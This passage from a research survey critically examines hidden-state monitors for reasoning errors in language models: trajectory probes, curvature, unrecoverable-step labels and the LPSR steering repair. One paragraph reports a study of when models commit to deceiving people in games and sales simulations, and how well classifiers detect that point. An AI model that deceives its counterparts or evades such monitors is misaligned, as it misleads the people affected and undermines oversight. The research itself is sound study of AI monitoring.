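The student beat the linear probe on familiar data but fell close to chance on three of the four datasets when they were left out of its training data. It also did not transfer to other models, with an AUC of about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.33 and 0.59 on the others. Even on familiar data, it identified the exact first error in only 34.4 percent of ProcessBench traces, compared with 46.3 percent for a baseline that used the entropy of the model's token probabilities.

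The teacher transfers well between models, with AUCs from 0.90 to 0.92. But its AUC fell to 0.592 and 0.690 on the two mathematics sets when they were left out of training, even though it had the labels. Alvarez and Baheri still conclude that the teacher transfers stably, and they treat it as a "diagnostic upper bound" on the signal in the hidden states.

The labels can also create a signal where none exists. Suppose the step vectors are pure noise and four steps in a trace are correct. Those four steps help determine their own average, so they tend to lie closer to it than a wrong step does. After the scaling, the expected squared distance of a wrong step is (4 + 1)/(4 − 1), or 1.67, times that of a correct one. In 16 dimensions, ranking steps by this distance gives an AUC of about 0.84. The AUC would be about 0.98 with two correct steps and 0.65 with ten. Real steps are not independent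 noise, and the teacher's 0.592 shows that the leak does not guarantee a high score. But its AUC of 0.910 is not a reliable measure of what the hidden states contain. Running the same procedure on random vectors would show how much of that AUC could come from the labels.

The student doesn't have this problem, but its results have other possible explanations. Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, so a step's number alone helps predict its label. Answer length is another on HaluEval, where choosing the shorter answer is correct 95.9 percent of the time. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* leaves HaluEval out of its tests for this reason.

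The results also do not isolate the effect of movement. The student receives hidden states rather than speeds, and it may outperform the linear probe because its input includes the neighbouring steps. The natural comparison would be a teacher without speed, acceleration and change of direction, but Alvarez and Baheri do not report one.

### Reversals across the turns of a conversation

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, apply the change-of-direction measure to conversations between a simulated user and an AI agent. They take one hidden state per turn, at the end of the user's message and before the agent acts, from a fixed intermediate layer (layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B). With v_t = h_t − h_(t−1), their curvature is

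κ_t = cos(v_t, v_(t−1))

A value near 1 means the state keeps moving the same way, and a value near −1 means it reverses direction. A monitor can compute the measure during the conversation once it has three turns.

The tasks were mathematics and coding problems that the user revealed piece by piece, and customer service for an airline and a shop. In all six pairings of task and model that they compared, failed conversations had lower average curvature than successful ones. The gaps ranged from 0.030 to 0.148 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Liang and colleagues report no AUC, so these averages do not show how many failures an alarm would catch. (They also use curvature to decide when the agent should reason for longer.)

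Negative curvature, which they interpret as a reversal, can occur without the model abandoning a line of thought. If the states scatter independently around one fixed point, the average cosine between successive movements is −0.5, because the middle state of any three is added in the first movement and subtracted in the second. If the movements themselves were independent, the average would be 0. More negative curvature may therefore mean that the state keeps returning to the same neighbourhood, as it might when an agent gives several similar replies in a row. In the airline task, runs of three replies made up 23.6 percent of all three-action sequences in failed conversations but 9.1 percent in successful ones.

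Comparing sequences with the same actions controls for the choice of action. Liang and colleagues found the clearest difference between success and failure in sequences of three replies, and little difference in sequences made up mostly of data lookups. So the measure seems to detect more than the choice of action, at least in that setting.

Failed conversations were also longer. The study takes one state per turn, so long messages don't add extra points to the path. For mathematics, it also plots conversations against each other at the same turn number, which is a sound control. However, the six gaps are averages over whole conversations. If curvature tends to fall as any conversation goes on, failures would have lower averages simply because they include more late turns.

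The same problem affects a second measure, the rate at which the states spread out over successive turns. The states spread faster in successful conversations in all six pairings, though the difference is not significant in the two airline pairings. But if the spread rises at first and then levels off, a longer conversation will have a lower average rate whether or not it succeeds.

Curvature does not distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning in every system. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) studied COCONUT, a model that passes vectors from one reasoning step to the next instead of writing text. Total turning averaged 9.32 along correct paths and 9.38 along incorrect ones (p = 0.161), and the other path measures showed no substantial differences either.

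### From layer to layer

*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) tests whether simple measures of the hidden state's movement through the layers, such as speed and curvature, separate correct from incorrect reasoning. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the full difference vectors worked better than these measures. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* builds on this method but argues that taking differences discards the starting position, which is useful because the same movement may mean different things depending on where it starts.

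Its detector therefore combines three readings. The motion reading passes the layer-to-layer differences at every token through a recurrent neural network. The region reading assigns the state at the answer's last token to one of 128 learned regions, so two states in the same region give the same reading. The direction reading measures where the state points, not where it is moving. It takes the answer's states at six layers, divides each by its length, and compresses the results.

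The detector scores a multiple-choice question paired with each possible answer in turn, and the answer with the highest score is its choice. The researchers trained it on one of six question sets at a time and tested it on that set and seven others. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the six training sets.

| Reading | Same question set | Unseen question sets |
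|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 76.1 | 57.2 |
| Motion only | 77.3 | 62.9 |
| Motion, region and direction | 81.9 | 71.8 |

The detector based on motion was barely better than the single-state probe on familiar questions, but it lost less accuracy on new ones. We would expect this if taking differences removed shortcuts. However, the advantage over the probe did not hold for larger models. On three of the training sets, motion led the probe by 2.7 points with Llama, matched it with Qwen2.5-14B and trailed it by 2.5 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The combined detector did better than either one on all three models.

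Most of the combined detector's strength on reasoning questions seems to come from position. In a version that scores each reading separately, accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions was 73.2 percent with direction alone, 59.4 percent with motion alone, and 75.1 percent with all three readings. For checking claims against supplied evidence, motion scored higher than direction, at 60.3 percent against 53.1 percent, and the combination reached 65.0 percent. However, the direction reading isn't purely static, because it uses states from six layers and could capture changes between them.

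The choice of layers also mattered. When the region and direction readings used six layers from the middle third of the network, the detector averaged 75.6 percent on reasoning questions, compared with 63.7 percent for the early third, 69.5 percent for the late third and 74.0 percent for all 32 layers. (The main results use a wider range, which the researchers had fixed before this comparison.)

### Does movement hide the wording of the answer?

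A detector that picks up an answer's wording may learn to associate certain phrases with correct answers in one question set. To test for this, the researchers tried to recover the wording of correct ARC-Challenge answers from each reading. They used a regression to predict a numerical summary of each answer's meaning and reported R², the share of variation the regression explained on new answers. They also checked whether answers with similar readings had similar wording. A ratio of 1 means the wording was no more similar than in random pairs.

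| Reading | Numbers in the reading | R² | Similarity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over the answer | 4,096 | 0.191 | 3.13 |
| Hidden state, last token | 4,096 | 0.086 | 2.26 |
| Motion | 256 | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| Direction | 32 | 0.009 | 1.32 |
| Region | 32 | −0.003 | 1.05 |

All three readings leak far less wording than the hidden state does, but this may have little to do with taking differences between layers. The hidden states in the table are raw, while each reading is the compressed output of a network trained to pick correct answers. The direction reading by design involves no subtraction between layers, and it leaks almost as little as the motion reading. A fairer comparison would be to train a network to compress single hidden states to the same size and then run the same test.

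The detector also can't yet serve as a monitor. It only compares complete answers supplied to it and never has to classify a single answer, so the results provide no alarm threshold or false-positive rate. The answers are short choices, not long chains of reasoning containing an error.

### Movement against a probe of the same layers

The closest test of a usable monitor comes from medicine. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, check each reasoning step for factual errors as soon as the model has written it. Their detector, PULSE, averages the hidden states of the step's tokens at each layer and measures how the average changes through a range of layers. The first measure is the length of each movement relative to the distance between the two ends of the range:

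‖s(ℓ+1) − s(ℓ)‖ / ‖s(end) − s(start)‖

Summed over the layers, the first measure equals one divided by directness. Every step passes through the same layers, so a long step has no more points on its path than a short one, unlike a long trace in token-to-token measures. The second measure is the angle between the averages at neighbouring layers, divided by the angle between the averages at the first and last layers.

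The table compares this detector's AUCs for detecting wrong steps with those of ReProbe, an earlier detector that uses the hidden states of a step's last token at all layers. Both were trained on data from medical exam questions.

| Model | Test questions | PULSE | ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | medical | 0.739 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | biology | 0.727 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | medical | 0.753 | 0.743 |
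| Llama-3.1-8B | biology | 0.793 | 0.741 |

As with multiple-choice questions, there is almost no difference on familiar material and an advantage of about 0.05 on a new subject. That advantage is fragile. In a follow-up analysis of the Qwen traces, Zhao and colleagues could use 4,097 of the original 4,257 biology steps, and PULSE's AUC was only 0.018 higher than ReProbe's (0.712 to 0.694). ReProbe had the larger area under the precision-recall curve, by 0.438 to 0.417. When they also removed steps containing words of doubt such as "might" or "unclear", PULSE had an AUC of 0.704 and ReProbe 0.697, which is within PULSE's interval of 0.677 to 0.728.

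The two detectors differ in more than their use of movement, since PULSE averages over a whole step while ReProbe reads one token. Step length may also have an effect. Zhao and colleagues plot steps of similar length and show that wrong steps still follow more erratic paths, but they do not report AUCs for matched steps.

The choice of layers made little difference here. On validation data from the medical questions, the AUC was 0.746 for the first third of the Qwen model's layers, 0.749 for the middle third and 0.730 for the last. The chosen range, layers 7 to 25, reached 0.759.

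The best-supported benefit of tracking the hidden state's movement between layers is better transfer to new question sets, though the gain depends on the model and is smaller when compared with a probe that reads many layers. On familiar questions, movement adds about one percentage point of accuracy to a single-layer probe and at most 0.01 of AUC to a probe of all layers. None of these comparisons uses right and wrong attempts at the same problem, and Bulut's early probe did no better than chance on that test. Subtracting one layer's state from another's may remove some of the information about difficulty, but Gjølbye and colleagues found that paths still varied with difficulty after they corrected for length, so a monitor based on movement could also be responding to question difficulty.

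## Can a monitor find the step at which the solution was lost?

A probe trained on final answers can indicate that a trace will probably fail. To decide how far back to go, a monitor would also need to find the step from which the model can't recover. Subhnil and colleagues identify this step by having the model continue from successive prefixes of the trace.

The idea of locating the step where a solution was lost comes from research on training. *Self-Explore* (2024) looked for the "first pit" in a wrong solution, the first step from which none of several sampled completions reached the right answer, and trained the model to make that step less likely. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to identify "critical" steps. Training that emphasised these steps did about as well as training on eight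 times as many correct synthetic solutions.

### From repeated continuations to an unrecoverable step

Let p_t be the success rate after step t, the share of continuations from that point that reach the right answer. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. The rate can fall to zero and rise again, either because the model later catches its mistake or because a handful of continuations all happened to fail. Subhnil and colleagues therefore define a best reachable value, the highest rate at the current step or any later step of the same trace:

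V*_t = max(p_t, p_(t+1), …, p_T)

where T is the last step. The unrecoverable step is the first t at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. The rates in this example are invented.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

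The last prefix with a rate above 0.1 ends at step 4, so step 5 is the unrecoverable step. The *Self-Explore* rule would have given step 3, where all eight continuations failed. The rule that Subhnil and colleagues attribute to Setlur and colleagues takes the first step with the lowest rate, so it would also have given step 3. In the real data, this lowest-rate rule gave the same step as the best-reachable-value rule on only 15.4 percent of the relevant traces for the smaller model and 12.5 percent for the larger one.

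The threshold of 0.1 allows for one lucky guess in 16 continuations, since a prefix with a success rate of 0.0625 still counts as lost. One success in eight gives a rate of 0.125, so with eight continuations a prefix counts as lost only if all of them fail.

### Three kinds of wrong trace

This definition divides wrong traces into three groups. In a capability gap, the best reachable value is already 0.1 or less at step 0. In a trace lost midway, which Subhnil and colleagues call a PIT, it falls to that level at a later step. In a near miss, it never falls that low. A near miss is possible because the model also generates new continuations from the end of its reasoning, and more than a tenth of those may give the right answer even though the original attempt did not.

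The researchers collected 144,000 traces from each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They merged short paragraphs until every step had at least 400 tokens, so a "step" is a long passage, not a single line of algebra. They ran continuations at steps 0, 1 and 2, and at every second step after that.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong traces | 28,699 | 24,871 |
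| Capability gaps | 56% | 53% |
| Lost midway | 39% | 38% |
| Near misses | 5% | 9% |
| Median position of the unrecoverable step | 70% | 75% |

Labeling a trace a capability gap is weaker evidence than the name suggests that the model can never solve the problem. The original traces could use about 16,000 tokens, while each continuation had to finish within 4,096. If a problem takes the model 10,000 tokens, continuations from the early steps will fail even if those steps are sound. If the model then makes a mistake at 5,000 tokens, no prefix will have a successful continuation, and the trace will count as a capability gap instead of a solution lost midway. The limit may also make losses look later than they are, because it excludes early losses from the group of traces lost midway.

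Also, 47 percent of the wrong 4B traces come from problems whose reference answer is yes, no or a letter. Continuations can easily reach the correct answer to these problems through an invalid argument, and the success rate is based only on the final answer.

Many traces may contain no decisive mistake for a monitor to find. The best reachable value was usually already low just before the unrecoverable step, and only some traces still had a value above 0.25. With eight continuations, a fall from 0.125 to 0 means one fewer success, so the unrecoverable step often marks where a small chance of success dropped below the threshold.

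Other data also suggest that mistakes often appear well before the point of loss. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) located a false equation in about a third of the 1,068 failures it examined, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared the two kinds of label by running eight continuations from each step of the hand-marked ProcessBench solutions. On problems that the continuing model usually solved, the label from the continuations tended to fall later than the annotators' label, usually by a short distance, because the model first repaired the mistake and failed only as further errors accumulated. On problems that were hard for the model, the continuations often failed even from a correct prefix, so the label came too early. Which step counts as unrecoverable therefore depends on the model that writes the continuations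 as well as on the text.

### What the correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues first trained a probe on final answers, as most earlier studies had done. Their "confidence probe" is a small transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters that reads hidden states from layers 23 and 24, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They chose these layers by comparing how well probes on different layers told right traces from wrong ones at the middle steps. Layer 23 did best for both models, though most neighbouring layers did about as well.

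This is the probe whose AUC of 0.81 only slightly exceeded that of the classifier based on text features. Adding the probe's score to those features raised the classifier's AUC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contained some information that the features lacked. But the probe's own AUC fell to 0.73 (4B) and 0.72 (8B) when the researchers removed the part of its score predictable from trace length, problem difficulty and three other variables. Even this adjustment may not remove the whole effect of difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues found in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) that difficulty can also account for high AUCs in predicting the failures of AI agents.

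The next table shows the percentage of wrong traces that the probe missed in each of the three groups. A wrong trace counts as missed if the probe assigned a probability of 0.5 or higher to a correct answer.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| Lost midway | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Near misses | 49.0 | 46.6 |

Weighted by group size, these rates imply that the probe missed roughly 70 percent of all wrong traces at 4B and 78 percent at 8B. This is compatible with its good calibration. More than 80 percent of traces were right, so a calibrated probe puts the probability of success below one half only when the evidence of failure is strong.

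Moving the cutoff would not remove the difference between the groups. With the 8B model, a random trace lost midway got a higher confidence score than a random near miss 76 percent of the time. After controls for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best reachable value at step 0, the miss rate was still 12.5 percentage points higher for traces lost midway. With the 4B model, the adjusted difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum the researchers had set in advance for an effect.

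This may be because a lost trace has usually settled on its wrong answer while a near miss is still wavering, and a correctness probe learns to associate wavering with error. The study did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the probe is weakest on the traces that going back a few steps might save. The distinction matters because no single remedy works for every failure. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026), trying again was enough for 43 percent of failed problems, while none of the interventions tested worked for 20 percent.

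### The same hidden states in the opposite order

A second probe, the "combined probe," used the same layers but ranked the two groups in the opposite order. It also learned from final answers on correct traces, but on wrong traces it learned to predict the success rate at each tested prefix. At the final step, it scored the trace lost midway above the near miss in 36 percent of pairs at 4B and 40 percent at 8B, compared with 67 and 76 percent for the confidence probe.

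The training targets suggest why. Suppose two traces both end in a wrong answer, but 40 percent of continuations from the end of the first would succeed, while none from the end of the second would. The confidence probe is trained to output 0 for both, so any order it gives them comes from their resemblance to correct traces. The combined probe is trained to output 0.4 for the first and 0 for the second, which pushes it to score near misses above lost traces.

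The two probes also differed in how they weighted the steps, how long they trained and whether they could look ahead in the trace, so the experiment does not prove that the targets caused the reversal. Training a probe with the confidence probe's design on the combined probe's targets would be a cleaner test. The result still shows that the model can have an internal sign that a trace is lost even when the confidence score is high, because the hidden states support both orders and the probe's training determines which one appears.

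Another design, the "value probe", was trained only on near misses and traces lost midway. It separated the two with an AUC of 0.91, which is less impressive than it looks because the groups are defined by the same success rates that the probe was trained to predict. Subhnil and colleagues also conclude that its estimates at individual steps are inaccurate, since predicting zero everywhere gave a lower average absolute error (0.104 compared with 0.123 for the 4B model). That comparison is too harsh, and squared error would have been a fairer measure. Suppose the success rate is 0 at 70 percent of steps and 0.4 at the rest, and nothing distinguishes the two kinds of step. The correct forecast at every step is then the average, 0.12, but its average absolute error is 0.168, compared with 0.12 for always predicting zero.

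It was harder to tell whether the model lacked the ability to solve a problem or lost the solution midway. The confidence probe missed both kinds of failure at nearly the same rate. A classifier did better using the output of transcoders, networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as many features, few of which are active at once. Its AUC was 0.721 at 8B and 0.667 at 4B, compared with 0.666 and 0.618 for the best method that used no internal data. Hidden states from the same layers scored only 0.646 and 0.580, below that method at both sizes. The classifier also needs a completed trace that is already known to be wrong, so it could guide a second attempt but not interrupt the first.

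### A guess based on length

To test whether probes can find the unrecoverable step, Subhnil and colleagues compared them with a rule that uses only the number of steps L:

predicted step = round(f · (L − 1))

They fitted the single number f on other traces. With f = 0.75, for example, the rule picks step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. A prediction counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the labelled one, so any label from 13 to 17 would count. Five steps contain at least 2,000 tokens, so the test is lenient.

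The rule works because the unrecoverable steps cluster late in the trace. If they were spread evenly over 21 steps, any five-step window within the trace would contain 24 percent of them. The fitted rule scored between 45 and 50 percent in the main comparisons. A probe that scored 45 percent might therefore have learned only that losses come late, even if it seemed to have found something in the hidden states.

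The most direct comparison was with a "pointer probe", trained to identify the unrecoverable step from the whole trace. The table also includes the value probe and a probe trained on final answers that picks the step where its predicted success drops most.

| Probe | Model | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, average score of five runs | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Five pointer probes combined, rare failures weighted up | 4B | 49.5% | 46.9% |
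| Five pointer probes combined, equal weights | 4B | 48.6% | 46.9% |
| Value probe | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final-answer probe | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value probe | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe did better than the rule. The pointer probe did worse in all ten runs, five with each weighting, but the runs shared the same 2,289 test traces, so they are not independent. The interval for the difference in the first row runs from −2.6 to +1.4 percentage points, which is effectively a tie. The value and final-answer probes were clearly worse than the rule.

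Averaging the predictions of five pointer probes gave a small gain. The probes also learned a side task, naming the kind of failure. When rare kinds counted for more in that task, the gain was 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. With equal weights it was 1.7 points, and the interval included zero. These results are compatible, so there is little reason to think the weighting helped. Together they suggest that the hidden states contain a little information about where the solution was lost beyond what length provides. On roughly a third of the traces, either an individual pointer probe or the rule scored a hit, but not both.

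The geometry of hidden states was no better at identifying the unrecoverable step than at identifying the first wrong step. Subhnil and colleagues measured how far each step's hidden state was from those of correct traces for the same problem. This distance identified the unrecoverable step with an AUC of about 0.55, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the step's relative position in the trace.

### How much the labels limit the result

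A probe can't match labels that are partly random. If one continuation in four would succeed from some prefix, all eight will still fail 10 percent of the time. Errors in the other direction may matter more, because the best reachable value takes a maximum over many noisy rates. Suppose a trace is effectively lost, with a 2 percent chance of success from each of ten later prefixes. The probability that at least one of the 80 continuations succeeds is

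1 − 0.98^80 ≈ 0.80

and a single success out of eight is enough to mark that prefix as recoverable. Noise of this kind pushes the labelled step later. The researchers reduced the problem by repeating some tests with 16 continuations, which supplied more than 70 percent of their labels for the unrecoverable step. Even so, labels based on 16 continuations agreed with a more thorough reference only 75 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for eight.

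A separate set of 4B traces, labelled with four or eight continuations per prefix, also shows label noise. Of the traces classified as lost midway in this set, 815 also appear in the main data, and 84 of those are in a different group there. Subhnil and colleagues therefore say that the highest score a perfect predictor could reach is unknown, and they regard label noise as the main limit on their result.

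A programming error also affected the inputs. The researchers intended to read the hidden state at the end of each step but did not correct for the padding that lines up traces of different lengths in a batch, so each reading was up to 512 tokens too early. For about half the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not rerun the experiments with corrected positions, so a probe with correctly aligned inputs might do better. All the results come from one family of models working on hard mathematics.

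Searching with new continuations remains the more reliable way to locate the step. On the separate set, a search that tested 6.6 prefixes per trace came within two steps of the label in 80.4 percent of cases. The search used the same success rates that defined the labels, so this figure can't be compared with the probes' scores. With four or more continuations per prefix, the search also has to generate at least 26 partial solutions for each trace, which a working probe would avoid.

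### What a prefix can reveal

The pointer probe and the length rule both need the finished trace. An online monitor has a harder task, because whether a step is unrecoverable can depend on what the model writes afterwards. Suppose the chance of success falls to 5 percent at step 6. In most continuations it never recovers, so step 6 is the unrecoverable step. In a few, the model checks its work at step 8, the chance rises to 40 percent, and a new mistake ruins the solution at step 9. The unrecoverable step is then step 9, although the first six steps are identical. Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that no function of the prefix can exactly determine the best reachable value if that value differs between continuations.

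This limit may be mild in practice. The current chance of success equals the average chance after the next step, taken over everything the model might write. A trace whose current chance is p therefore has a probability of at most p/v of ever reaching a higher chance v. For example, a trace at 2 percent has at most a one in five probability of getting back to 10 percent. A monitor that measured the current chance accurately could therefore identify such a trace as probably lost, though not with certainty. The proof also does not explain why the pointer and value probes failed, since both had access to the whole trace.

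The confidence probe uses only the steps so far, so its results indicate how much signal a monitor would have in real time. At 8B, its predicted probability of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the unrecoverable step than at the trace's other steps, but most of that gap came from the step's late position. Compared with steps at a similar depth in the same trace, the predicted probability was only 0.5 points lower on average, which is a very weak signal for an alarm. At 4B, the same comparison showed no detectable difference.

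Results on deception are somewhat more encouraging. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied when models commit to deceiving someone in games and simulated dealings, such as bluffing at cards or selling a used car. They ran 50 continuations from each tested sentence and looked for sentences that raised the probability of deception by more than 0.3. The first such jump, when there was one, came on average 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. Classifiers that read the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prefix detected these sentences with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.71 in settings absent from their training data, while word counts reached at most 0.54.

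A sudden jump measured with 50 continuations is a more clearly defined target than a small chance drifting below a threshold, which may partly explain why these classifiers did better. But only 16 to 58 percent of the deceptive traces contained a jump, so even a perfect jump detector would miss many of these traces. Merrill and Srivastava also compared hidden states with words and attention patterns, but not with position alone, the baseline that the probes for mathematics could not beat.

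## Does acting on an alarm correct the answer?

Gupta and Kumar built their detector to trigger a repair, which they call Latent Phase-Shift Rollback (LPSR). When the detector raises an alarm, the program goes back one token, adds a small stored vector to the hidden state at layer 16, and has the model choose the token again. With LPSR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 44.0 percent of the MATH-500 problems, up from 28.8 percent. The gain is surprisingly large, given that the alarm barely beat chance on the 200 held-out problems. Most other attempts to repair reasoning with an internal error signal have gained little or nothing.

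### Going back one token

Each repair has four steps.

1. The program discards the token the model was about to write and restores the key-value cache to its state before that step.
2. It compares the flagged hidden state with 142 stored vectors of length 1 and picks the one with the largest inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries).
3. It multiplies that vector by 0.1, adds it to the output of layer 16 and runs the step again.
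4. The model writes whichever token now scores highest and carries on.

The program checks each token before writing it, so a one-token rollback removes nothing from the trace, and a wrong sign already in the text stays there. Longer rollbacks lowered accuracy on 100 validation problems, from 44.3 percent with one token to 41.8 percent with two and 39.1 percent with three.

The push is also small. Gupta and Kumar report that it changes the length of the hidden state by between −2 and +5 percent. A vector of length 0.1 can turn a state of length 2 by at most 2.9 degrees, and a longer state by less, while the alarm requires a turn of about 127 degrees. So the push can hardly undo the phase shift. It may still change the answer, because it can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and one different token can change the rest of the solution.

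But a push in a random direction could do that too. Gupta and Kumar tested a fixed vector without an alarm, and it scored 29.0 percent, almost the same as ordinary generation. They did not test random vectors at the flagged tokens, or the stored vectors at random tokens. Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of vector matters. Validation accuracy rose from 38.1 to 44.3 percent as they increased the number of clusters used to build the vectors from 32 to 256, and the gain almost disappeared when they moved the procedure to layer 14.

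### The accuracy results

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each of three sets. GSM8K has 1,319 problems here, and the AIME set has 60 from 2024 and 2025 combined.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 28.8 | 79.8 | 8.3 |
| LPSR | 44.0 | 81.6 | 8.3 |
| Majority vote over 16 attempts | 36.2 | 88.1 | 8.3 |
| Prompt to check each step | 19.8 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
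| Fixed vector, no alarm | 29.0 | 80.5 | 1.7 |

On MATH-500, LPSR fixed 80 answers that ordinary generation got wrong and broke 4 that it got right. Chance can't explain this result, because it would produce about as many fixes as breaks. On GSM8K, LPSR solved about 24 more problems than ordinary generation, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the majority vote did much better. On AIME, LPSR and ordinary generation both solved 5 of the 60 problems.

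Gupta and Kumar call the self-checking prompt's poor score their strongest evidence that monitoring the residual stream is necessary, but it shows only that this prompt hurts this model's performance. The majority vote raised accuracy without any monitoring. They also did not test having the model start over, instead of steering it, when the alarm goes off.

The token counts are harder to explain. The majority vote used 4,070 tokens per problem, or 254 per attempt, while LPSR used 752. Each rollback takes one extra pass through the model, and LPSR averaged 1.61 rollbacks per problem, so the rollbacks themselves account for only one or two of the roughly 500 tokens LPSR used beyond a single attempt. On the 38 percent of problems without an alarm, LPSR should produce the same text as ordinary generation. If those solutions average 254 tokens, the others must average about 1,060.

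Solutions may become four times as long after an alarm, perhaps because the model starts the problem again. Or the methods may have run with different token limits, so some of the 80 fixes could be solutions that ordinary generation did not have enough tokens to finish. Rerunning both methods with the same generous limit would settle this.

### Does the method choose the right vector?

Gupta and Kumar offer a proof that their selection rule picks the best available vector. Let h be the flagged state, h* the state the model should have been in, δ a stored vector of length 1 and α the strength of the push. The aim is to make the squared distance

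‖h + αδ − h*‖²

as small as possible. Expanding it gives

‖h − h*‖² − 2α δ · (h* − h) + α²

Only the middle term depends on the choice of vector, so the best δ is the one with the largest inner product with h* − h, the correction the state needs. The proof then replaces δ · (h* − h) with δ · h, arguing that h* is close to h because the push is small. But a small push doesn't mean that the right state is nearby, and if it were, the needed correction would be close to zero, not to h.

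For example, let h = (1, 0) and h* = (0, 1), and suppose the stored vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rule picks (1, 0), which points the same way as the faulty state. With α = 0.1, adding this vector raises the squared distance to h* from 2 to 2.21, while adding (0, 1) would have lowered it to 1.81.

The rule even tends to reject the right vector when the model repeats a known error. Each stored vector comes from differences of the form h̃ − h, where h is the state in a wrong solution and h̃ is the state in a correct one. If exactly the same h occurs again, the ideal correction is h̃ − h, and its inner product with h is

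h̃ · h − ‖h‖²

When the two states have the same length, this inner product can't be greater than zero, so any stored vector with a positive inner product will score higher. It would be better to choose the stored error whose wrong state most resembles the current one.

The way the stored vectors were built is also a problem. Gupta and Kumar ran the model on 1,000 training problems and found the first phase shift in each wrong solution. They then fed the model the reference solution and subtracted the wrong solution's state from the reference solution's state at the same token number. If the first phase shift came at token 47, they used the 47th token of both texts. But two solutions to the same problem rarely reach the same step at the same token. The 47th token might be a bracket in one and "therefore" in the other, so the vector would also include the difference between those two tokens.

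Averaging many differences could cancel this noise, but there are too few. If the model failed on the training problems as often as on the test problems, there were at most about 712 differences, an average of fewer than three for each of the 256 clusters.

Gupta and Kumar then orthogonalised the cluster averages (adjusted them to be at right angles to one another), which left 142 vectors. Orthogonal vectors of equal length are all equally far apart, so they can't form groups. The ten main directions of variation explain about 7 percent of the variation among the stored vectors, as 142 such vectors would (10/142). Gupta and Kumar nevertheless interpret groups among the vectors as types of error, and describe the vector that fixed the factoring example as coming from a "sign correction" cluster. These groups are probably an artefact of the plotting method.

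### Can different problems share a correction?

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give a separate reason to doubt that a shared set of vectors can correct many problems. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B with each question twice, once for reasoning and once for only the answer. They then replaced the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt with hidden states from the written reasoning, one at a time, a technique called activation patching. About 17 percent of these states led to the right answer.

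For each question, researchers averaged the hidden states that led to correct answers and subtracted half the average of those that did not. They then turned the answer-only prompt's hidden state at layer 29 to point in the resulting direction. This raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 percent, above the 69 percent the model reached with written reasoning. On questions the model got wrong with both the answer-only and reasoning prompts, the method produced the right answer 64 percent of the time.

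Changing one hidden state can be enough to produce a right answer, but computing the direction of that change required knowing the answer. For a yes-or-no question, averaging the states that worked may simply mean averaging the states that lead to "yes". That can't explain the results on the arithmetic tasks, where the model wrote out short calculations before answering.

The directions also did not generalise. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged them over all the questions in a task, accuracy went back to 46 percent, even on the questions the directions came from. A model they trained to predict each question's direction from the prompt did no better. LPSR has 142 vectors instead of one average, so these results don't rule out that it works. But it would have to choose a suitable correction using only the current state, which is close to what the trained predictor failed to do.

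### How much can an alarm gain?

Whatever the repair method, its effect on accuracy depends on five quantities:

gain = b · r · f − (1 − b) · q · k

Here b is the share of answers that are wrong without the method, r is the alarm's recall, and f is the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong answers that become right. The second term is the damage, where q is the false-positive rate and k is the breakage rate, the share of flagged correct answers that become wrong.

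For LPSR on MATH-500, ordinary generation got 356 of the 500 answers wrong. The method fixed 80 of these, so r · f is 80/356, or 0.225. It broke 4 of the 144 correct answers, so q · k is 4/144, or 0.028. The gain is

0.712 × 0.225 − 0.288 × 0.028 = 0.152

which matches the 15.2 points in the table. With the same rates, the method would break even on a model that gets 11 percent of its answers wrong. A model that gets only 5 percent wrong would lose about 1.5 points, because there are few answers to fix and many to break.

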